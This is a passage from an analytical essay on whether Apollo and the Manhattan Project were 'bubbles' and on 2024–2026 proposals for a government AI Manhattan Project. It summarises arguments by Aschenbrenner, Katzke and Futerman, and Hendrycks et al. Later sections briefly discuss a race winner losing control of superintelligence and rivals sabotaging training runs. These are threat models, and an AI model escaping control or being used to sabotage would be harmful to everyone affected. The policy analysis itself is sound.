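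There is better evidence for the secular longing that *Boom* calls thymos, though it comes from people who did not control the budget. Von Braun had wanted to go into space since reading Jules Verne as a boy. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the spacecraft, quotes a team of scientists planning the study of lunar minerals, who wrote in 1964 that the project was "primarily a glorious adventure" and needed no other justification.

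### One chance in ten

Goldstein says that, according to *Boom*, NASA's own analysis found a 90% chance of missing the deadline. Gisler and Sornette report the same odds without naming the study, and say they were the main reason for a July 13, 1963 *New York Times* headline about a lunar program in crisis.

The study was almost certainly by John Disher and Del Tischler, two NASA engineers who did not work directly on Apollo. George Mueller asked them for an independent assessment when he took over human spaceflight that September, so their study can't have caused a headline in July. Logsdon recounts that on September 28 they told Mueller NASA was unlikely to land within the decade "with acceptable risk" and would probably make its first attempt in late 1971. Their pessimism was about the date, not about whether anyone could reach the Moon. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager, found the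 briefing unsatisfactory and, by some accounts, wanted the material destroyed.

Seamans's reaction fits the idea of a bubble, but Mueller took the warning seriously and changed the plan. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), he ordered what became known as all-up testing. Von Braun's team had always tested one stage of a rocket at a time, flying a live first stage with dead weight on top and adding a live second stage only after the first had proved reliable. Mueller wanted the first flight of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, to have three live stages and a spacecraft. NASA would lose everything above the first stage if that stage failed, but if it worked, the same flight would test the rest and save months.

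In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, another NASA history, von Braun recalled that all-up testing sounded unrealistic to rocketeers who had learned never to make more than one major change between flights. His colleague Ernst Stuhlinger, quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2015), said that Mueller convinced them "not with a technical argument but with a psychological argument." That sounds like a bubble, but the Air Force had already used all-up testing on its Minuteman missile, which Mueller had worked on, and von Braun agreed only on condition that NASA kept fallback plans.

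The first Saturn V flew without a crew in November 1967 and performed almost perfectly. The second, also uncrewed, had problems in all three stages in April 1968. The third launched Apollo 8, which took three astronauts into orbit around the Moon that December.

Low had proposed that mission in August because the lunar lander was late. Even Mueller, who was in charge, had doubts. According to Logsdon, he warned that the public could see the flight as a "precipitous, risky venture where the propaganda value is the only gain," and he worried that enthusiasm inside NASA might be suppressing justified concerns. The social bubble hypothesis predicts that effect. However, NASA committed itself only after a successful flight in Earth orbit and two days of reviews.

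### The Apollo 1 fire

On January 27, 1967, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were in a sealed capsule on the launch pad, rehearsing a countdown, when fire broke out in the pure oxygen around them. Toxic gases killed them in less than a minute. *Chariots for Apollo* notes that NASA's 1963 specifications had already called for parts that would minimize the risk of fire in pure oxygen. In late 1965 the program's director, Samuel Phillips, had told North American that he found no substantial basis for confidence in its future performance. Webb learned of this criticism only after a senator asked him about it at a public hearing.

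Haigh quotes the mission controller Gene Kranz, who told his team afterward that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule." Kranz said that every part of the program was in trouble and none of them had stood up to stop it. This is a weakness of Hobart's local optimism, because when engineers look after their own parts and leave the whole to somebody else, it is easy for nobody to call a halt.

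NASA stopped crewed flights for 20 months while North American fixed the spacecraft under Low's close supervision. Webb threatened to take the Apollo contracts elsewhere, which forced the company to replace the head of its space division. The deadline did not change, and in November 1967 NASA still planned to land by late 1969. It later saved time by skipping some of the flights in that plan.

The astronauts had at least agreed to take risks, unlike the people of Chicago when Fermi started his reactor. Grissom had said in 1965 that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life." But he could consent only to dangers he knew about. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that before the investigation he would have climbed into the same capsule without concern.

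One of Apollo's risks did extend to people outside the program. The National Academy of Sciences' space board feared that astronauts might bring back living organisms from the Moon, and in 1962 it asked NASA to plan a quarantine. NASA did little for about three years. In March 1969, months before the landing, critics complained to Congress that NASA was still not being careful enough, and for a while it looked as though they might delay the launch. Critics could not have delayed the Manhattan Project in this way when its physicists worried about igniting the atmosphere. *Boom* counts poor accountability among the sources of progress, but Apollo met its deadline despite public hearings and a hostile press.

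### Was the public carried away?

The polls don't show much mass enthusiasm. In 1964, 64% to 69% of Americans favored landing an American on the Moon. By the summer of 1965, a third wanted to cut the space budget and only 16% wanted to raise it. Three and a half years later, those figures were 40% and 14%. Gisler and Sornette describe the 1965 result as 66% positive, which counts everyone who did not ask for cuts as a supporter. *The Political Machine Behind the Apollo Program*, Palladium's review of Charles Fishman's history *One Giant Leap*, says that approval never rose above 50%. The sources probably rely on different poll questions, since people can favor a Moon landing and still object to its cost.

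Many scientists also objected. The editor of *Science* polled colleagues with no stake in NASA, who voted against the program 110 to 3. The funding was not secure either. Johnson later wrote that Apollo was never really a national commitment because "the program had to be justified and money appropriated year after year."

Apollo's budget nearly quadrupled between fiscal 1963 and 1964, just as criticism was mounting. In *Going to the Moon in a bubble*, Ball notes that Gisler and Sornette themselves credit the landing largely to the determination of a few key figures, especially Johnson. He thinks this partly undermines their hypothesis that Apollo was a bubble, because there was little of the widespread fervor that marks an economic bubble. This would not trouble Hobart, since his bubbles are small groups of believers, and he says himself that people turned against Apollo when they realized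 what it would cost.

Belief in Apollo most plausibly fed on itself in Washington. Johnson won over legislators and business leaders one by one, and Gisler and Sornette argue that each powerful supporter made it easier for the next to join. But support was fragile even there. On November 18, 1963, the Senate voted to cut NASA's request by $612 million, and White House budget staff were asking whether to back off from the landing. Kennedy was killed four days later, and the program became in part a memorial to him, which gave it a source of support that did not come from feedback among enthusiasts.

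### The offer to go together

Kennedy had been looking for a way out of the race. In June 1961 he suggested a joint lunar mission to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, without success. On September 20, 1963, he proposed it publicly at the United Nations, asking why a first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition." The proposal dismayed some of Apollo's supporters in Congress. Logsdon thinks it was more than public relations, since the White House then worked out a plan in which Soviet robotic missions would support an American landing. On November 12 Kennedy ordered Webb to take charge of developing such cooperation, but Johnson did not pursue it as president.

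The Soviet Union had no landing program when Kennedy made the offer. Its leaders did not approve one until 1964, and they never funded it properly. So for its first three years Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, was racing a rival that had not entered the race. American intelligence was better this time. Analysts saw no sign of a Soviet landing program in the early years, and in 1968 the CIA expected no Soviet landing attempt before the second half of 1971. Webb still spoke publicly about a giant Soviet rocket, which did exist, and the apparent competition helped him defend his budget.

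### Chips

*Boom*'s main example of a spillover from Apollo is the integrated circuit, or chip. According to Goldstein, the book says that NASA bought 60% of the chips made in the United States in 1963. Haigh and Palladium confirm that NASA was a vital early customer, but neither gives a market share. The figure is plausible because chips were still far too expensive for most uses on the ground, so NASA's purchases would have been a large share of a very small market.

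The Apollo guidance computer had to be light and reliable, and each one used about 5,000 simple chips. The MIT laboratory that designed it rejected a whole batch of chips if one sample's weight was off by 1/2000 of a gram. Hobart says that NASA ordered more chips than it needed so that the chipmaker, Fairchild, wouldn't run out of cash. Haigh says that Apollo's demand lowered the price of a chip from around $1,000 to about $20, while Palladium puts it at $1.58 by 1969. Gordon Moore, who worked at Fairchild and later became famous for Moore's law, considered Apollo the critical buyer.

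It is much harder to say how long the industry would have taken without Apollo. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* points out that spillovers spread so widely that estimating them for a single project can be intractable. Haigh thinks a quarter of the money would surely have achieved more at the National Science Foundation. He may be right about technology in general, but a research grant does not create a customer who will buy chips at $1,000 each.

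### After the landing

No one has landed on the Moon since 1972. NASA canceled Apollo 18, 19 and 20 and used its remaining hardware for little more than a small space station and a docking with a Soviet spacecraft.

Hobart compares this to the bust after a financial bubble. People had believed in a future among the stars, then overreacted by deciding the opposite was true and that problems on Earth should come first. Gisler and Sornette also think the rapid loss of interest shows that the earlier enthusiasm was excessive.

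The timing fits a political explanation better than a bubble. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966 and had fallen by almost a third by 1969. In a market bubble, money keeps coming in until investors lose faith, but Apollo's funding fell before its greatest success. Logsdon attributes NASA's decline to the cost of the Vietnam War and of Johnson's social programs, which left Johnson unwilling to pay for anything big after Apollo. In August 1968, eleven months before the landing, Webb began shutting down production of the Saturn V because it had no further missions. Richard Nixon, who became president in 1969, had little interest in restoring the funding.

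Kennedy's definite goal also gave Apollo an end point, which NASA reached in July 1969 when it landed men on the Moon and brought them home. According to the critique in The New Atlantis, the rush left a poor base for anything further, because NASA had built huge rockets that it could use only once. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the agency's budget may even have ended up lower than it would have been with steady growth.

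### Why governments?

Goldstein asks Hobart what it means that the book's two central cases are both government projects. Hobart answers that the government of the time was unusually capable. The ambitious people who had joined it in the Depression rose quickly through New Deal projects, got to know one another and learned how to get large things done. The Second World War and then the Korean War kept that knowledge in use.

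This suits the Manhattan Project better than Apollo. Webb had served in the Truman administration, but many of Apollo's other leaders came from missile programs. Mueller had worked for an Air Force contractor, Phillips brought about 20 officers from the Air Force, and von Braun's team had built missiles for the Army. Apollo was also not purely a government effort. At the end of 1965, NASA had 34,300 employees, while 376,700 people worked for its contractors.

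Admirers and critics disagree about how well the state ran Apollo. Palladium credits Webb with keeping political graft out of the program, but Logsdon reports that NASA surveyed 23 sites for its new spacecraft center and chose Houston, the home district of the congressman who chaired the subcommittee controlling NASA's budget.

Hobart's answer explains how the government could carry out such a project, but not why private investors didn't fund it. Kennedy wanted to show the world that the United States could overtake the Soviet Union, and no company could have charged anyone for that.

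## Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project, 2024–2026

Private investors would not have paid for a Moon landing, but they are spending more on AI than the government spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The biggest companies spend about $700 billion a year on it, mostly on chips and data centers, according to the podcast episode *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*. Adjusted for inflation, that is about one Manhattan Project every three to four weeks, or one Apollo program every five months. Some people still want an AI Manhattan Project, a crash program led or funded by the government to build advanced AI, usually with the goal of doing so before China.

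### Huber and Hobart on AI

Neither Huber nor Hobart seems to have endorsed a state-led AI project. Hobart told *City Journal* that he and Huber had tried not to spend much of *Boom* on AI, partly because there are many other potential bubbles, such as healthcare. In Lux Capital's *Why financial booms and busts are the key to our progress*, an interview from shortly after the 2024 U.S. election, Danny Crichton asked what a national leader's agenda should be for the next ten years. Hobart suggested creating special economic zones and letting makers of the most advanced chips build first and face environmental review later, with a big fine if they had wiped out a species. Huber said the only concrete policy that follows from the book is "more collective illusion," and admitted that this might not be an attractive political pitch.

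Huber and Hobart's general view of risk would broadly suit a crash program. Huber told Blaze Media that the biggest risk civilization faces is taking too few risks, and that people can't keep obsessing over the downsides when the West's technological and cultural supremacy may be at stake. Hobart likewise calls inaction the real existential risk. He argues that a society that keeps doing what already works will slowly use up some finite resource, and its politics will become a fight over what is left.

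This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't help much in choosing between a fast AI program and a careful one. Hobart points out that if $600 billion of AI spending led nowhere, the United States would be $600 billion poorer and would make up the loss in a couple of years. That is true of wasted money, but the people who most fear AI worry about a loss that nobody could make up. Hobart also recommends that governments loosen rules gradually in some industries and see how fast they can go before problems appear. This approach works only if the first serious problem is survivable.

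Hobart says he is not a huge believer in existential risk from AI but tries to take it seriously. On What's Your Problem, he describes a future in which every white-collar job disappears and a tiny, unimaginably wealthy group rearranges the system to stay on top. He thinks many milder outcomes are possible, closer to what happened to accountants after spreadsheets arrived.

He is more enthusiastic about AI as a bubble. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Byrne Hobart* (2025), he argues that the AI bubble makes a whole supply chain expand together. If the chip manufacturer TSMC didn't believe in AI, it would build too few factories, Nvidia couldn't ship enough chips and models would stop improving. Wild valuations signal to every company in the chain that it is time to build. He worries about the aftermath of a crash. Mark Zuckerberg could start Facebook in a dorm room when investors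 were avoiding the internet, but AI needs so much capital that progress would stop if they abandoned it.

The analyst Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, used *Boom* in 2025 to argue that an AI bubble could be worth having. Most companies write off their AI chips over five years, so a crash would not leave much cheap computing behind. But new power plants and chip factories would last, and so would inventions that nobody would have funded in calmer times. By March 2026, when Stratechery published *Agents Over Bubbles*, Thompson no longer thought AI was in a bubble, though he joked that his saying so might be the best evidence of one. His reasons were that AI agents could now finish long tasks and check their own work, and that demand for computing far exceeded supply.

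Thompson was asking whether the spending had exceeded demand. Hobart's definition of a bubble depends on belief and investment reinforcing each other, as they plainly do in AI, so AI can be a bubble even if every data center pays for itself. When Microsoft's chief executive said on a call that underspending on AI was a bigger risk than overspending, Hobart noted that Microsoft's competitors were listening.

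### What the government would do

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of an AI Manhattan Project. In "IV. The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the U.S. government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the labs might become defense contractors, like Boeing, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, but he did not expect outright nationalization.

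Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a government project are that he thinks no startup can keep Chinese spies from stealing its models, no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world, and competing labs will not slow down when safety requires it. These reasons have little to do with a shortage of money. He says he is mainly predicting that the project will happen, though he also calls it the only sane option. He is not confident that the government would run it competently.

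Aschenbrenner borrows much from the 1940s. Fermi waited months for $6,000 of government money after Einstein's letter, and Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, believed that slow officials had delayed the work by at least a year. Aschenbrenner concludes that if a government AI project is coming anyway, it should start early. He would bring in allies on the model of the secret wartime pact between Roosevelt and Churchill, and later offer other countries peaceful uses of the technology if they gave up their own projects. But he would not copy the wartime secrecy toward Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

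A forecast like this can help fulfill itself. If officials in Washington and Beijing believe a race is inevitable, each side has a reason to start first and can point to the other's preparations as proof. Hobart sees the same feedback among colleagues in the early Manhattan Project, but here it also operates between rivals.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation in its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), as MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon to give the work priority for supplies. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with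 industry. Contractors did employ most of the workers on those projects, but they were building something that only the government wanted, whereas AI companies already have other customers and plans of their own.

The program the government has launched is narrower. In November 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission and compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training AI models and running automated research. The order gave the department 270 days, or until August 2026, to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The order could not appropriate money, and it did not put the government in charge of building AGI. The department had earlier called for a "new Manhattan Project" on social media. Common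 Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objected that the original was a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science.

At the end of 2026, the leading American AI labs are still separate private companies. But the government can pressure them without an AI Manhattan Project. Earlier in the year, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

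Some people who want the United States to win the AI race think a state takeover would be a mistake. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about how powerful AI will become but argues that most military technologies never needed to be nationalized. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen, who gave Huber and Hobart early feedback on *Boom*, argues that the United States would lose the race if it either nationalized AI or slowed it down. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to make such a project succeed, warns after more than 100 interviews that it would not be easy to set up and secure.

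The theory in *Boom* gives little support to a government takeover of AI. AI already has the believers, money and parallel work that a bubble is supposed to supply. In Hobart's account, chipmakers and power companies expand because they can see what everybody else is building. If the most important work became secret, they would have to rely on government orders instead. Aschenbrenner may be right that the danger of theft justifies this secrecy, but then the project would be worth having for security, despite its effect on the bubble.

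### The argument against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue against a race to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They base their argument on two assumptions that supporters of a race generally share: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this.

1. If both assumptions are true, the side that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack before it is too late, so a race could start a war between nuclear powers.
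2. If there is no war, the race still leaves less time to learn how to control the system, and the winner may lose control of it.
3. If the winner does keep control, whoever runs the project holds more power than any court or legislature can check. The United States could win the race and lose its democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would be better off if neither built superintelligence, as long as each could trust the other to hold back. The problem is then to verify that both are holding back, which is hard but easier than persuading a country to give up something it would want whatever the other side did.

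The argument is strongest if superintelligence would give the country that builds it first a decisive military advantage. If the advantage is large but not decisive, a country might want to be ahead without its rival feeling desperate enough to start a war. That possibility weakens the first step of the argument. It also weakens the case for a crash program, because coming second would no longer be a disaster.

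*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concentrates on the first step. It was written by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), they write that a Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide." They expect rivals to sabotage the project instead, perhaps by corrupting a training run and, if that failed, by attacking the data center. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

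The Allied attacks on the Norwegian heavy-water plant are a small precedent, though Germany could not attack Oak Ridge in the same way. A giant AI data center is much more exposed than Oak Ridge was, because it is hard to hide and needs a huge supply of electricity.

Supporters of a race reply that the other side may not stop. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China is ahead. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner adds that if China steals an American lab's models, the lab's caution no longer protects anyone.

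These are serious objections to stopping alone, but they have less force against an agreement that both sides can verify. Kuiken's advice to assume the worst also has a poor record, since roughly the same assumption led the Manhattan Project to race a German bomb program that did not exist. If a country assumes its rival is racing, whatever the evidence, it cannot find out that it can slow down.

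### When parallel work multiplies the danger

Suppose four independent AI projects each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that affects everyone. The chance that all four avoid causing one is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3.9%.

The same arithmetic made it sensible for the Manhattan Project to build several plants at once. But if each project has a 40% chance of success, each new one adds less to the chance that at least one succeeds, and the fourth adds only 8.6 percentage points. The fourth also adds about one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, almost as much as the first. If a catastrophe is ten times as bad as success is good, the fourth project does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

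This is one of the better arguments for merging the labs. If three of the four projects are American and one is Chinese, a merger leaves two projects and cuts the total risk to about 2%. But if the merger also convinces both governments that they are in an all-out race, and the hurry doubles each project's risk to 2%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%, about the same as before the merger. A state project makes the world safer only if easing the race at home lowers the risk more than intensifying the race abroad raises it.

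The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. The projects also would not be fully independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken idea about how to control AI, closing three of them would reduce the total risk by less than it would if their risks were independent. The possibility of igniting the atmosphere was an extreme case of shared risk, because if the physicists had been wrong, the first bomb test would have killed everyone, whichever country ran it.

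### How the three cases compare

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | AI Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An atomic bomb | A Moon landing and safe return | AI at least as good as people at all intellectual work |
| Finish line | A test explosion, then use in war | A landing by the end of 1969 | No agreed test, and stronger systems would follow |
| Funding | About $2 billion of public money | Up to $25 billion of public money | Public money on top of vast private spending |
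| Secrecy | Hidden from most of Congress | Debated in public | Secure sites, with congressional oversight in Aschenbrenner's version |
| Knowledge of the rival | Poor until late 1944 | Fairly good | Better for data centers than for research |
| Who bears the harm | Workers and bombed civilians | Mainly astronauts | Potentially everybody |

The most important difference may be that AGI has no clear test of completion. NASA could work backward from a landing because everyone would know when it had happened. The first country to reach AGI would probably feel obliged to keep going to stay ahead. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* criticizes comparisons of a Manhattan Project, an Apollo program and other designs for saying little about how to exit them afterward. Apollo's managers had the same problem on a smaller scale, and the only result was that the program ended.

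Apollo is also a limited guide to AI because different people bear the harm. Astronauts agreed to most of the risks they took. Huber says bubbles can be very risky for individuals or industries in the short run while the eventual reward is civilizational, but a failure of advanced AI could also harm civilization as a whole.

### Can the race be slowed?

Export controls could let the United States slow its AI development without losing its lead. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a shortage of chips would make it harder for China to overtake the United States during a pause. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that news of the Chinese company DeepSeek's progress was helpful because the administration was considering tighter controls. The AI Futures Project lists both imposing and removing export controls among the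 competing plans for AI. China could also make up for some of the missing chips with better algorithms or stolen models.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on at least one limit, affirming that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This shows that the two rivals can agree on a danger they share, although it does not restrict how capable AI may become. An understanding between two presidents could also lapse under a successor, as Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon mission did when his successor did not pursue it.

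A single lab could slow down without waiting for either government, but that would probably gain little time. In 2025 Thompson wrote in Stratechery that the best models often keep their lead for weeks rather than years. If a leading lab paused for six weeks while a rival two weeks behind kept working, the rival would take the lead, and the most capable AI would arrive only about two weeks late. The delay would last the full six weeks only if the rival paused too.
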